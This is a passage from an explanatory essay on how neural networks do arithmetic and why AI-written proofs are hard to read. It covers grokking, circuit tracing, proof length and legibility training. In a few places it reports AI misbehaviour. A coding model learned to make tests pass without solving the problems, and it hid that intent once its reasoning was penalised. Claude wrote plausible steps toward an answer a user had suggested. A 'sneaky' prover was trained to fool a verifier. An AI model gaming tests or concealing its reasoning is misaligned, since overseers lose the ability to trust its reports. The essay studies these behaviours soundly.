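It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for the others. On the seven-hour clock, when a is 5 and b is 4, the answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

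With 113 hours, the answers next to the right one would score more than 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds and adds up their scores:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here k is the speed of the clock and αₖ is the weight the network gives it. Only the right answer gets the top score on all five clocks. If the weights were equal, the right answer would score 5 and the two adjacent answers would score about −2.

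Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. If the clocks had been only a by-product of some other method, removing everything else should have ruined the network's performance.

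### From memorising to a general method

This clock has 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and it looks like sudden insight if you see only the network's answers.

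Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final method used, they could track how the method developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the clocks. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, even for examples it had already memorised. The researchers could tell because removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged its performance on those examples. Its results on unseen pairs barely changed during this time and jumped only in the third phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the network shed the memorised answers. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller numbers in the network, and the clocks needed smaller numbers than memorising did. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never made the jump.

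A network can memorise and develop a general method at the same time, and the general method may not show in its test scores. Someone who tested this network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. The case also shows that rewarding only correct answers in training can produce a method a mathematician would recognise.

Other networks solve the same problem differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one simpler kind of network uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for a clock of 113 hours, and networks learn different circuits under different training settings. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these differences. Other operations are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*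 (2024) notes that some have no known formula to look for, so it measures general features instead, such as how few frequencies a network relies on. A complete explanation like the one for addition is therefore unusual even among very small networks.

### How language models add

A language model has to learn addition alongside everything else in its training text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method. They replace parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate them, then trace the steps through this replacement model. Because the imitation may be inaccurate, they check the result by intervening on the original model.

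The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used only the last digits and found that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The component for 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the correct year ended in 5. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model had learned a reusable piece of arithmetic rather than just memorised common sums.

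In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 along a kind of helix, a structure closer to the clocks. Position along the helix's length gives a number's size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give its other properties. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 have the same angle because they have the same last digit.

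To test this in the model GPT-J, they replaced its real activations for a number with ones calculated from the helix. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a different formula with the same number of terms. They also found that GPT-J's middle layers build a helix for the sum, which the later layers turn into an answer. They could not isolate the step that gets from the two numbers to their sum, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The central step of the proposed method is therefore still a guess, although the evidence for the method's inputs and outputs is strong.

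*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-J and three other models, argues instead that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following a single method. These heuristics are many small rules that each narrow down the answer. The paper's main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron activates when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to last digits, remainders or the size of one of the numbers. An answer between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and its remainder on division by 3 would show which one it is.

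In the model the researchers studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to do arithmetic, and 91% of these followed a rule the researchers could identify. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still got most of these problems right because other rules also supported the correct answer. When no neurons were switched off, its mistakes seemed to happen because the rules that applied supported the right answer too weakly, not because too few rules applied.

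The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 follows a rule, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like a hand on a ten-hour clock, so the two groups may be describing some of the same neurons. They disagree about whether those neurons work together as one method. If they do, accuracy should depend mainly on how precisely the model represents the numbers. A collection of separate rules could work well in some ranges and badly in others with no underlying reason for the difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock method may be only one of several that a model uses. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* gives a less flattering account, in which models learn the simplest available shortcuts from a few digits of the question to one digit of the answer.

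### What this explains about models' mistakes

Language models sometimes solve a sum but fail when the same sum appears in a word problem. They may have a separate method for each format, or one method that they sometimes fail to apply. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared sums, word problems and computer code in three models from Meta's Llama family. They found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. When a model had solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes.

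Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from how active the shared neurons were, rather than from a different circuit. The overlap between formats supports this, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they look. The copied activations came from the second half of the network, where a probe can already decode the answer, so the researchers may have copied in the answer itself. That would not show that the model had a working method in the cases where it failed.

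Knowing a model's method can also help predict where it will fail. A model that writes a number from left to right must choose the first digit before writing the later ones, so it has to anticipate whether they will produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models do this by looking one digit ahead. For two numbers, that is enough unless the next digits add up to 9, as one pair of digits in ten does. In 147 + 253, for example, the tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, so the first digit of the answer could be 3 or 4, depending on the units. With three numbers, the carry can be as large as 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous, and one in five sets of three digits has one of these totals. The method should therefore work less well with more numbers, and *The Lookahead Limitation* found this weakness in all the models it investigated. A model can avoid the problem by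 writing out its working or using a calculator, as current models often do.

### When a model explains its own arithmetic

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the Anthropic researchers asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the trace showed no sign of it. The model learned to add by being trained to predict numbers correctly and learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match how it adds.

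People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position. An inaccurate account is therefore weak evidence that a model can't add or doesn't understand addition, and much better evidence that asking a model how it reached an answer won't tell researchers how it did.

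The model had answered 36 + 59 in a single step, so it had no written working to report. Written working can also be unreliable, even though a model can use what it has already written. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when a user gave Claude a difficult calculation and suggested a possible answer, Claude settled on the number the calculation should end at and then found steps that led to it. To a reader, those steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation.

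### Learning from a network

Looking inside a network has sometimes taught people something about the subject it was trained on. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots, which mathematicians define as closed loops in space. A knot can be described by its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, or by the volume and other geometric measurements of the space around it. Nobody knew of a strong connection between the two.

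The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested a connection between them. They then tested how much the prediction changed when they slightly changed each measurement. Three measurements mattered far more than the others, and a network trained on those alone did about as well. The mathematicians combined the three into one new quantity, which they called the natural slope, and conjectured that it is about twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. They found counterexamples to this first version, added another geometric measurement to the limit, and proved the corrected statement.

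The mathematicians needed to know only which measurements the network relied on, not how it calculated its predictions. They then found the theorem and proved it themselves, so the proof doesn't depend on the network. People can therefore learn a good deal of mathematics from a network while understanding very little about how it works.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in a neural network that were new to people. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which is a weighted combination of them. To find concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, they looked for combinations whose values were higher along the line of play it chose than along those it rejected. They favoured combinations that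 used as few activations as possible, to exclude irrelevant ones.

This produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to contain something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and it had to be teachable to another AI system that did not yet have it. They then chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. In one of these, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

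Four of the world's top grandmasters first tried to solve a set of these positions, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first set. The study had only four players and compared them only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The players' comments are further evidence, because they showed that the players understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

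Nobody had to put the concepts into words, because grandmasters are very good at generalising from examples. This might be harder to repeat in mathematics. Number theorists could study many cases in which a model chooses a certain kind of construction and get a sense of when it works, but they would still have to turn that sense into a statement and prove it. The knot theorists did this, but for a relationship between a few numbers rather than a method of proof.

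### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An explanation of a network can be plausible but cover only the typical cases, which makes it easy to overestimate how well one understands the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing explanations more strictly by using them to prove that the network performs well. A better explanation makes a shorter proof possible.

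Researchers trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, without understanding how it works. But the researchers had also worked out its method. The network gives each number a weight and mostly copies the number with the greatest weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 48, 49 and 50 have weights in the ratio 1 to 3.4 to 11.8. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can cover large groups of inputs at once.

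| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate parts, and the fact that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller explanation, including how the weights grow | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were about 99.9% accurate, so the gap between that figure and 70.2% shows how much the fuller explanation leaves out. The parts it doesn't cover look like random noise and do little harm in practice, but a proof can't assume they are harmless. It has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and these allowances quickly add up. A proof's length alone is not a good measure of understanding, because a proof that guarantees nothing can be arbitrarily short. A better measure is how much a proof of a given length can guarantee.

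This measure fits the view that understanding is a form of compression, and it is less likely to mislead than a feeling of insight. But a computer might find a short proof that no person could follow. The measure also requires an exact definition of success. For a theorem-proving model, that could be acceptance by Lean, but researchers would still have to analyse a network many thousands of times larger. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that formal guarantees of this general kind remain difficult to extend to modern networks.

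### Research-level proofs

Nobody has traced how a model found a research-level proof. Published studies of model circuits still mostly concern much simpler tasks. In October 2026, while OpenAI was releasing its 722 manuscripts, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) examined whether language models use different parts for language and arithmetic.

The size of the task is one obstacle. The Anthropic trace explains how a model produced one short answer to one short question. Claude's August work on the zeta function involved dozens of subagents, and an important idea may have developed gradually across many of them. Access is another obstacle. Most of the researchers who studied arithmetic used models that anyone can download, but companies have not released the models that proved the famous theorems. It is also harder to know what to look for in a new proof.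 People already knew several ways to add and could check whether a network used one of them, but the useful idea in a new proof may not have a name yet.

Nguyen raises more basic problems. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and a large network's computation may have no description short enough for a person to understand. The first problem is manageable because interventions can rule out explanations, as they did with the idea that the clock network only memorised. The second may be a real limit, but a single decision may have a short description even if the whole network has none. Mathematicians would learn a lot just from an explanation of why Claude chose √X.

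A model's written reasoning can help explain how it reached a result. In the unit distance case, mathematicians could read a passage in which the model considered where counterexamples might come from. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but how far it can be trusted depends on how the model was trained. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan in its written reasoning, so a second model could catch the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions but still cheated much of the time.

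Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning, and a model trained without it should be more open about its reasoning. Even so, a mathematician can't tell from a model's written working alone whether a stated reason is the one the model relied on. For example, a model that tried many chain lengths and kept the one that worked could still write a convincing argument for √X.

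Researchers can test written reasoning as they test activations, by changing it and observing the effect. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely by task. Anthropic could try this with the Riemann proof if it kept the records. It could restart Claude just before the choice of √X, remove the stated reason or replace it with a bad one, and see whether Claude still chose the same length. If it did, researchers would have to look for the real reason elsewhere in the text or in the activations. If the choice changed as researchers would expect from the stated reason, that would be the first direct evidence of why a model took a particular step in a major proof.

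## Why machine proofs are hard to read

Even if researchers found out why Claude chose √X, the Riemann proof would still be hard to follow. The theorem may have no simple proof, models may write proofs in a way that people find difficult, or training may never have rewarded readable proofs. There is little anyone can do if the theorem has no simple proof, but developers can change how they train models, and people can rewrite the models' proofs.

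### Theorems with no short proof

Logicians have known since the 1930s that some short statements have only very long proofs. No computable function can take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement of n symbols is provable by running a proof checker on every string of up to f(n) symbols. But Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic.

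In the same year, Kurt Gödel stated that stronger axioms can shorten proofs enormously. He compared a series of systems of arithmetic, each allowing more abstract sets than the one before. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length L in one system but no proof shorter than f(L) in the system before it.

A sentence about its own proofs shows how this can happen. Take a consistent system S that includes arithmetic, and the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, S could confirm by calculation that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence and make S inconsistent. So no such proof exists, and the sentence is true. S can still prove it by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The argument that it is true is far shorter, but it assumes that S is consistent, which Gödel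 showed S cannot prove. A stronger system with this assumption as an axiom can use the short argument.

Lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, can shorten it almost as much. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas and each uses the one before it twice. Without lemmas, the author would have to write out the first argument 2²⁹ times, or more than 500 million. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an extreme example that the logician George Boolos described in 1984. It is an inference that takes a few pages to derive with lemmas, but whose derivation without them would not fit in the physical universe.

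These results guarantee that some theorems have no short proof, but they don't show that any particular theorem of 2026 is one of them. Showing that would require ruling out every shorter proof, and there are far too many to search. Most known examples are statements logicians designed for the purpose. A long first proof is only weak evidence that no short one exists, since Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its original length within five days. The theorem about 7,825 and Pythagorean triples is a better candidate, because after ten years its only known proof is still a search through cases.

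### How models prove what people have already proved

Researchers can find out what the model contributes by giving it theorems that already have readable proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. It did not see Euclid's proof or any other attempt.

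The researchers then compared which items each proof cited. Their measure divides the number of items two proofs share by the total number of different items they cite. If one proof cites four results and another cites three of those plus two others, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The three Opus runs scored about 0.68 against one another but 0.37 against Euclid's proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation. About 40% of the Opus citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Heath. Even when citing theorems, the models tended to cite earlier ones than Heath's proofs did. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up".

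In Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, Euclid shows that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. 6 is to 4 as 9 is to 6, so 10 is to 4 as 15 is to 6. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the model worked directly from the definition of equal ratios. By that definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd.

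This direct approach can be readable. It compares m(a + b) with nb. If n is greater than m, this means comparing ma with (n − m)b, and by assumption c and d give the same result. If n is not greater than m, then m(a + b) is always larger than nb, and likewise for c and d. Euclid's argument also assumes without proof that a fourth quantity in the right ratio exists, as editors have long pointed out. Working from basic definitions makes a long theory tedious to read, but it can make a single proof easier for someone who doesn't know the earlier theorems.

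Some of the difference from Euclid is only in what gets written down, because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, whereas Heath's text leaves many basic steps unstated. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route at a different level of detail, and 27% took a different route. The share taking a different route was 7% for Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. The study had only one human text, so it can't show how similar two people's independent proofs of the same propositions would be.

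But bookkeeping doesn't explain why the models cited older theorems. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer well-established results, its citations hardly changed. The Opus proofs also departed from Euclid's route more often when his own proof was longer, from 10% of the time for his shortest proofs to 69% for his longest. If this pattern extends to research, the hardest problems will probably get the least familiar arguments. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow.

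### First drafts of formal proofs

Aryal looked for similar habits in formal research proofs by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean library with Mathlib. If an argument of p steps appears u times, stating it once as a lemma shortens the proof when (u − 1)p is greater than u + 1. For example, a lemma shortens a proof in which a ten-step argument appears three times, because 20 is greater than 4. A lemma used only once always makes the formal proof slightly longer.

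In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer overall, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Aryal also calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Some of this gap came from Lean's automated commands, which write many steps into a proof without the author seeing them. Among proofs that did not use these commands, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

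Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them. Aryal found that the typical theorem in human research projects outside Mathlib took 29 steps, slightly more than the 27 in OpenAI's library. So machine proofs may be long partly because they are first drafts. OpenAI's proofs still contained about twice as many intermediate claims per step as the human projects, but this needn't make them harder to read. Most intermediate claims in Mathlib are also used only once, and they help a reader see how the argument is organised.

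Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a machine-written summary of another study of OpenAI's agents, gives a less favourable comparison. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs of main theorems were about 20 times as long as people's. Several years of maintenance had shortened human proofs by only a few percent, so if the summary is accurate, a lack of later editing can't account for most of the difference. But people may organise their proofs better before they release them.

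Tao said in June that agents in a project to formalise number theory were taking hours to finish tasks that had recently taken skilled volunteers weeks, though their proofs were long (*When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, 2026). In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he pointed out that an agent can prove a theorem without doing things that human authors do unasked, such as recording where they got stuck.

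### A proof that draws on many fields

A proof can also be hard to read because few people know all the mathematics it uses. Mathematicians had told Zador that AI proofs range over more fields than human ones, and he made his map to test this. He defined the fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, and he mapped five proofs. People found the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem about representing functions as sums of waves, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose members have few distinct sums. AI helped find the other two, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with 12 fields and 29% of its links running between fields.

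The figure of 12 fields for the Riemann proof is an "effective number", which depends on how evenly a proof's steps are spread across fields. A proof with its steps spread evenly over four fields would score 4, and one that used the same four fields but had most of its steps in one of them would score less.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, and he had only file names to work from for Fermat and Navier–Stokes, so the comparison between proofs is especially rough. Another automatic map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is also a reason for caution, because its field labels match a language model's classification of the same files only about half the time. Alpöge's code also builds many established theories that Mathlib lacked, which adds fields even where the new argument is simple.

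Two AI proofs are too few to tell from the map whether the breadth comes from the model or the theorem. Before anyone had a proof, Tao suggested that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis might need a new connection between areas of mathematics, and a human proof might have been just as broad. Either way, specialists reading the proof have to learn a lot of mathematics outside their own field, however well it is written.

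### Rewarding correct proofs and readable ones

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd argues that rewarding whatever a proof checker accepts will lead to unreadable proofs, since a clear proof gets the same reward as a tangled one. There are also far more tangled proofs than clear ones, because adding detours to a clear proof can produce countless longer versions. Training that rewards both equally is therefore unlikely to produce a clear one.

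Other influences on a model favour readable proofs. Language models start by imitating human writing, and a shorter answer takes less computing time. Companies may also reward clear writing separately, though outsiders don't know exactly how the models behind the 2026 results were trained. Illegibility could therefore arise in the way this argument describes, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

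OpenAI ran such an experiment on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, started with a model that had learned from human-written mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got more answers right, but despite its earlier training on human writing, its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right from wrong.

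The researchers then added a second, much weaker model, called the verifier, and trained the two in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The stronger model, called the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.
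3. In the next round, the verifier trains on these new solutions as well, so it learns to catch the mistakes that fooled it before.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier that saw only honest attempts might learn to give high scores to a confident style, and the prover could then score well without writing more clearly. By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as easily as those of the original model, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

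The results also depended on the verifier's strength. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as strong as the prover, the solutions were hard for people to read. Training a model against a verifier as strong as itself may therefore not teach it to write clearly for other readers.

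The experiment measured how well people could check simple solutions in 45 seconds, which requires much less than understanding why a theorem holds. But it showed that training only for correctness can by itself make solutions hard to read, since the problems were easy and people could write clear solutions to all of them. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the legibility tax by separating its reasoning from the proof it presents.

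*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) later tested a version of this idea. It left the solver unchanged and trained a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver lost no accuracy because it did not change, and the rewritten solutions seemed easier to follow, though the experiment did not test this with human readers. This suggests that the tax comes partly from asking one model to solve a problem and explain it at the same time.

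### Shortening a proof and making it readable

Formal proofs suit this kind of rewriting because Lean can check that each new version still proves the same theorem. Developers can therefore reward a model automatically for shortening a proof. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) was the first model trained to shorten proofs, and it learned without human examples of simplified proofs. The table compares its results with those for the Riemann proof, which Dehaye (2026) tracks in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

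| Proofs | How they became shorter | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems | ProofOptimizer | 87% |
| PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems | ProofOptimizer | 57% |
| AI proofs of problems from the 2025 Olympiad | ProofOptimizer | 49% |
| Riemann proof | Volunteers' trimming | 22% |
| Riemann proof | Anthropic's rewrite, readable edition | 97% |
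| Riemann proof | Anthropic's rewrite, compact edition | More than 99% |

Trimming removes steps that a proof doesn't need but doesn't change its structure. The much larger reduction came when Sernau's team rewrote the proof with Claude. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found that progress nearly stopped after that. Volunteers made more than 2,000 changes to the readable edition over the next two days, but it stayed at about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. He thinks that shortening it much further will take a new mathematical idea. Two days is too short to establish a limit, and Dehaye was developing an alternative approach, but his view is consistent with rewriting having shortened the proof much more than trimming did.

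The shortest version isn't the easiest to read. The readable edition is several times as long as the compact one, by either Rubinstein's line count or Dehaye's higher one. Shortening a proof can hide its important steps. Lean's omega command proves many simple facts about whole numbers, and replacing ten lines of arithmetic with it usually helps the reader. But if those lines contained the main idea, the shorter proof would be harder to understand. Aryal lists newer tools that turn parts of AI-generated proofs into reusable lemmas, which is closer to what a human editor does.

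So most of the excess length looks removable, and for formal proofs, removing it mainly takes computing time. It's less clear how much of the remaining difficulty can be removed. Nobody has yet found a short explanation of the hard estimate in the Riemann proof. The limits on proof length don't settle whether one exists, and specialists may have to spend months finding out.

Programs can reliably check formal rewrites but not explanations in ordinary prose, so a model rewarded for how clear its explanations seem might learn to write convincing ones that are wrong. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot as training went on, although flaws in the study's design make this result uncertain.

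Training could reduce this risk by rewarding explanations based on what a reader can do with them. A strong model could write a short list of hints, like those Gowers uses to measure a proof's difficulty, and a weaker model would try to rebuild the proof from them. Lean would check the result, so vague or misleading hints would usually get no reward. Running the weaker model many times would take a lot of computation, and hints that help a model might not help a person. In the 2024 experiment, though, training a model to write solutions suited to a weaker model did make the solutions easier for people to check.

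## Whether the gap is widening

Rewriting a proof after it comes out can make it easier to understand, but the gap can still grow if new proofs arrive faster than people can work through them. Showing that the gap is growing requires measuring both capability and understanding on at least two dates and explaining how the two are compared. For understanding of the result, one could count the open problems that AI solves each year and how many of those solutions an outside specialist can explain.

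Even with both counts, whether the gap is widening depends on how they are compared. The numbers in this example are invented and based on the assumption that mathematicians digest only results from the same year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New results | 100 | 300 |
| Results that mathematicians digest | 80 | 160 |
| Share digested | 80% | 53% |
| Backlog at the end of the year | 20 | 160 |

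In the second year, mathematicians digest twice as many results but a smaller share of that year's results, and the backlog is eight times as large. A backlog can grow even when the share rises. If mathematicians had digested 270 of the 300 results, the share would have risen to 90%, and the backlog would still have grown from 20 to 50.

The answer also depends on what counts as "digested." Most of the famous results of 2026 qualify if one outside specialist has to be able to explain them. If they have to be in textbooks, almost nothing from 2026 qualifies, and neither does much of what people proved in 2016. A fair comparison also has to measure results at the same age, for example by the share that specialists can explain within three months of release. Results from November 2026 can't be fully measured that way until February 2027.

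### Proofs and their readers

The amount of AI mathematics is better measured than people's understanding of it. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) cites a count of papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post preprints. Between March and 20 August 2026, the share of mathematics papers that disclosed a substantial contribution from AI rose from 1.4% to 14.1%. Some of this may be a rise in disclosure, because in June the Leiden Declaration asked authors to report their use of AI. The figure shows that AI mathematics is growing quickly, but it is little evidence of how much of it people understand, since the mathematicians who posted these papers may understand them perfectly well.

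The number of people who can read these papers changes much more slowly. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) says that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, and that universities under financial pressure are cutting the programmes that do so. West Virginia University voted in 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, the whole set would take 60 person-years. The world has tens of thousands of research mathematicians, but perhaps only a few dozen could easily read any given paper, and they have other work to do.

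The backlog grows without limit only if results arrive faster than readers can work through them, in which case each one also waits longer. As long as readers keep up, the average number of results waiting for an explanation equals the number released per month multiplied by the months each one waits. By Pagel's count, mathematicians solved about three famous problems a year until 2025, and 13 were solved in 2026. If each solution waited four months for an explanation, the average number waiting would have been one before 2026, and would hold steady at about four at the new rate.

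Mathematicians seem to be keeping up fairly well with AI results on famous problems. Specialists could explain the unit distance, Jacobian and Aaronson–Ambainis results within a month. The Riemann proof is taking longer, but it is only two weeks old and hundreds of mathematicians want to understand it.

Less famous results attract fewer readers. Tao wrote in August that websites such as the Erdős problems database already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in many cases no expert had volunteered to check them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them. He expects "proof indigestion" at every stage, with proofs piling up as they wait to be verified, written up readably, peer-reviewed and included in textbooks. But he also notes that before AI could produce such proofs, the literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer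 and referees were overworked, so AI is adding to an existing problem.

The same thing can happen in a group of two. Cosme Llópez describes a student who had written a bachelor's thesis formalising part of category theory in Lean. In a couple of nights, AI agents formalised the whole thesis again, along with part of a paper by the student's supervisor. Neither the student nor the supervisor has yet audited the results in detail. Cosme Llópez points out that the effort needed to formalise mathematics is falling faster than the effort needed to understand what has been proved and why it matters.

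Competition can also discourage people from explaining their results before they announce them, because they now risk losing credit for a proof if they spend weeks making it readable. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof about fluids, but the accompanying text was barely readable, and they had begun to work through it step by step. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI then heard about their work and turned to the version of the problem with an outside force. The company's agents needed only 88 hours, according to the headline of The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

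The backlog of AI results that nobody has digested therefore almost certainly grew in 2026. It is much less certain that the share people understand fell, because nobody has measured it. Contributors' disclosures on the preprint server Hexagon could help track that share over time.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians had little reason to measure understanding separately while the number of solved problems served as a substitute for it. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that this substitute no longer works. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

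The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one was a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding. AI systems can now produce solutions directly, and companies often announce them before anyone has isolated the ideas or written them up properly. The medallists conclude that the goals of companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned", and that mass-producing answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

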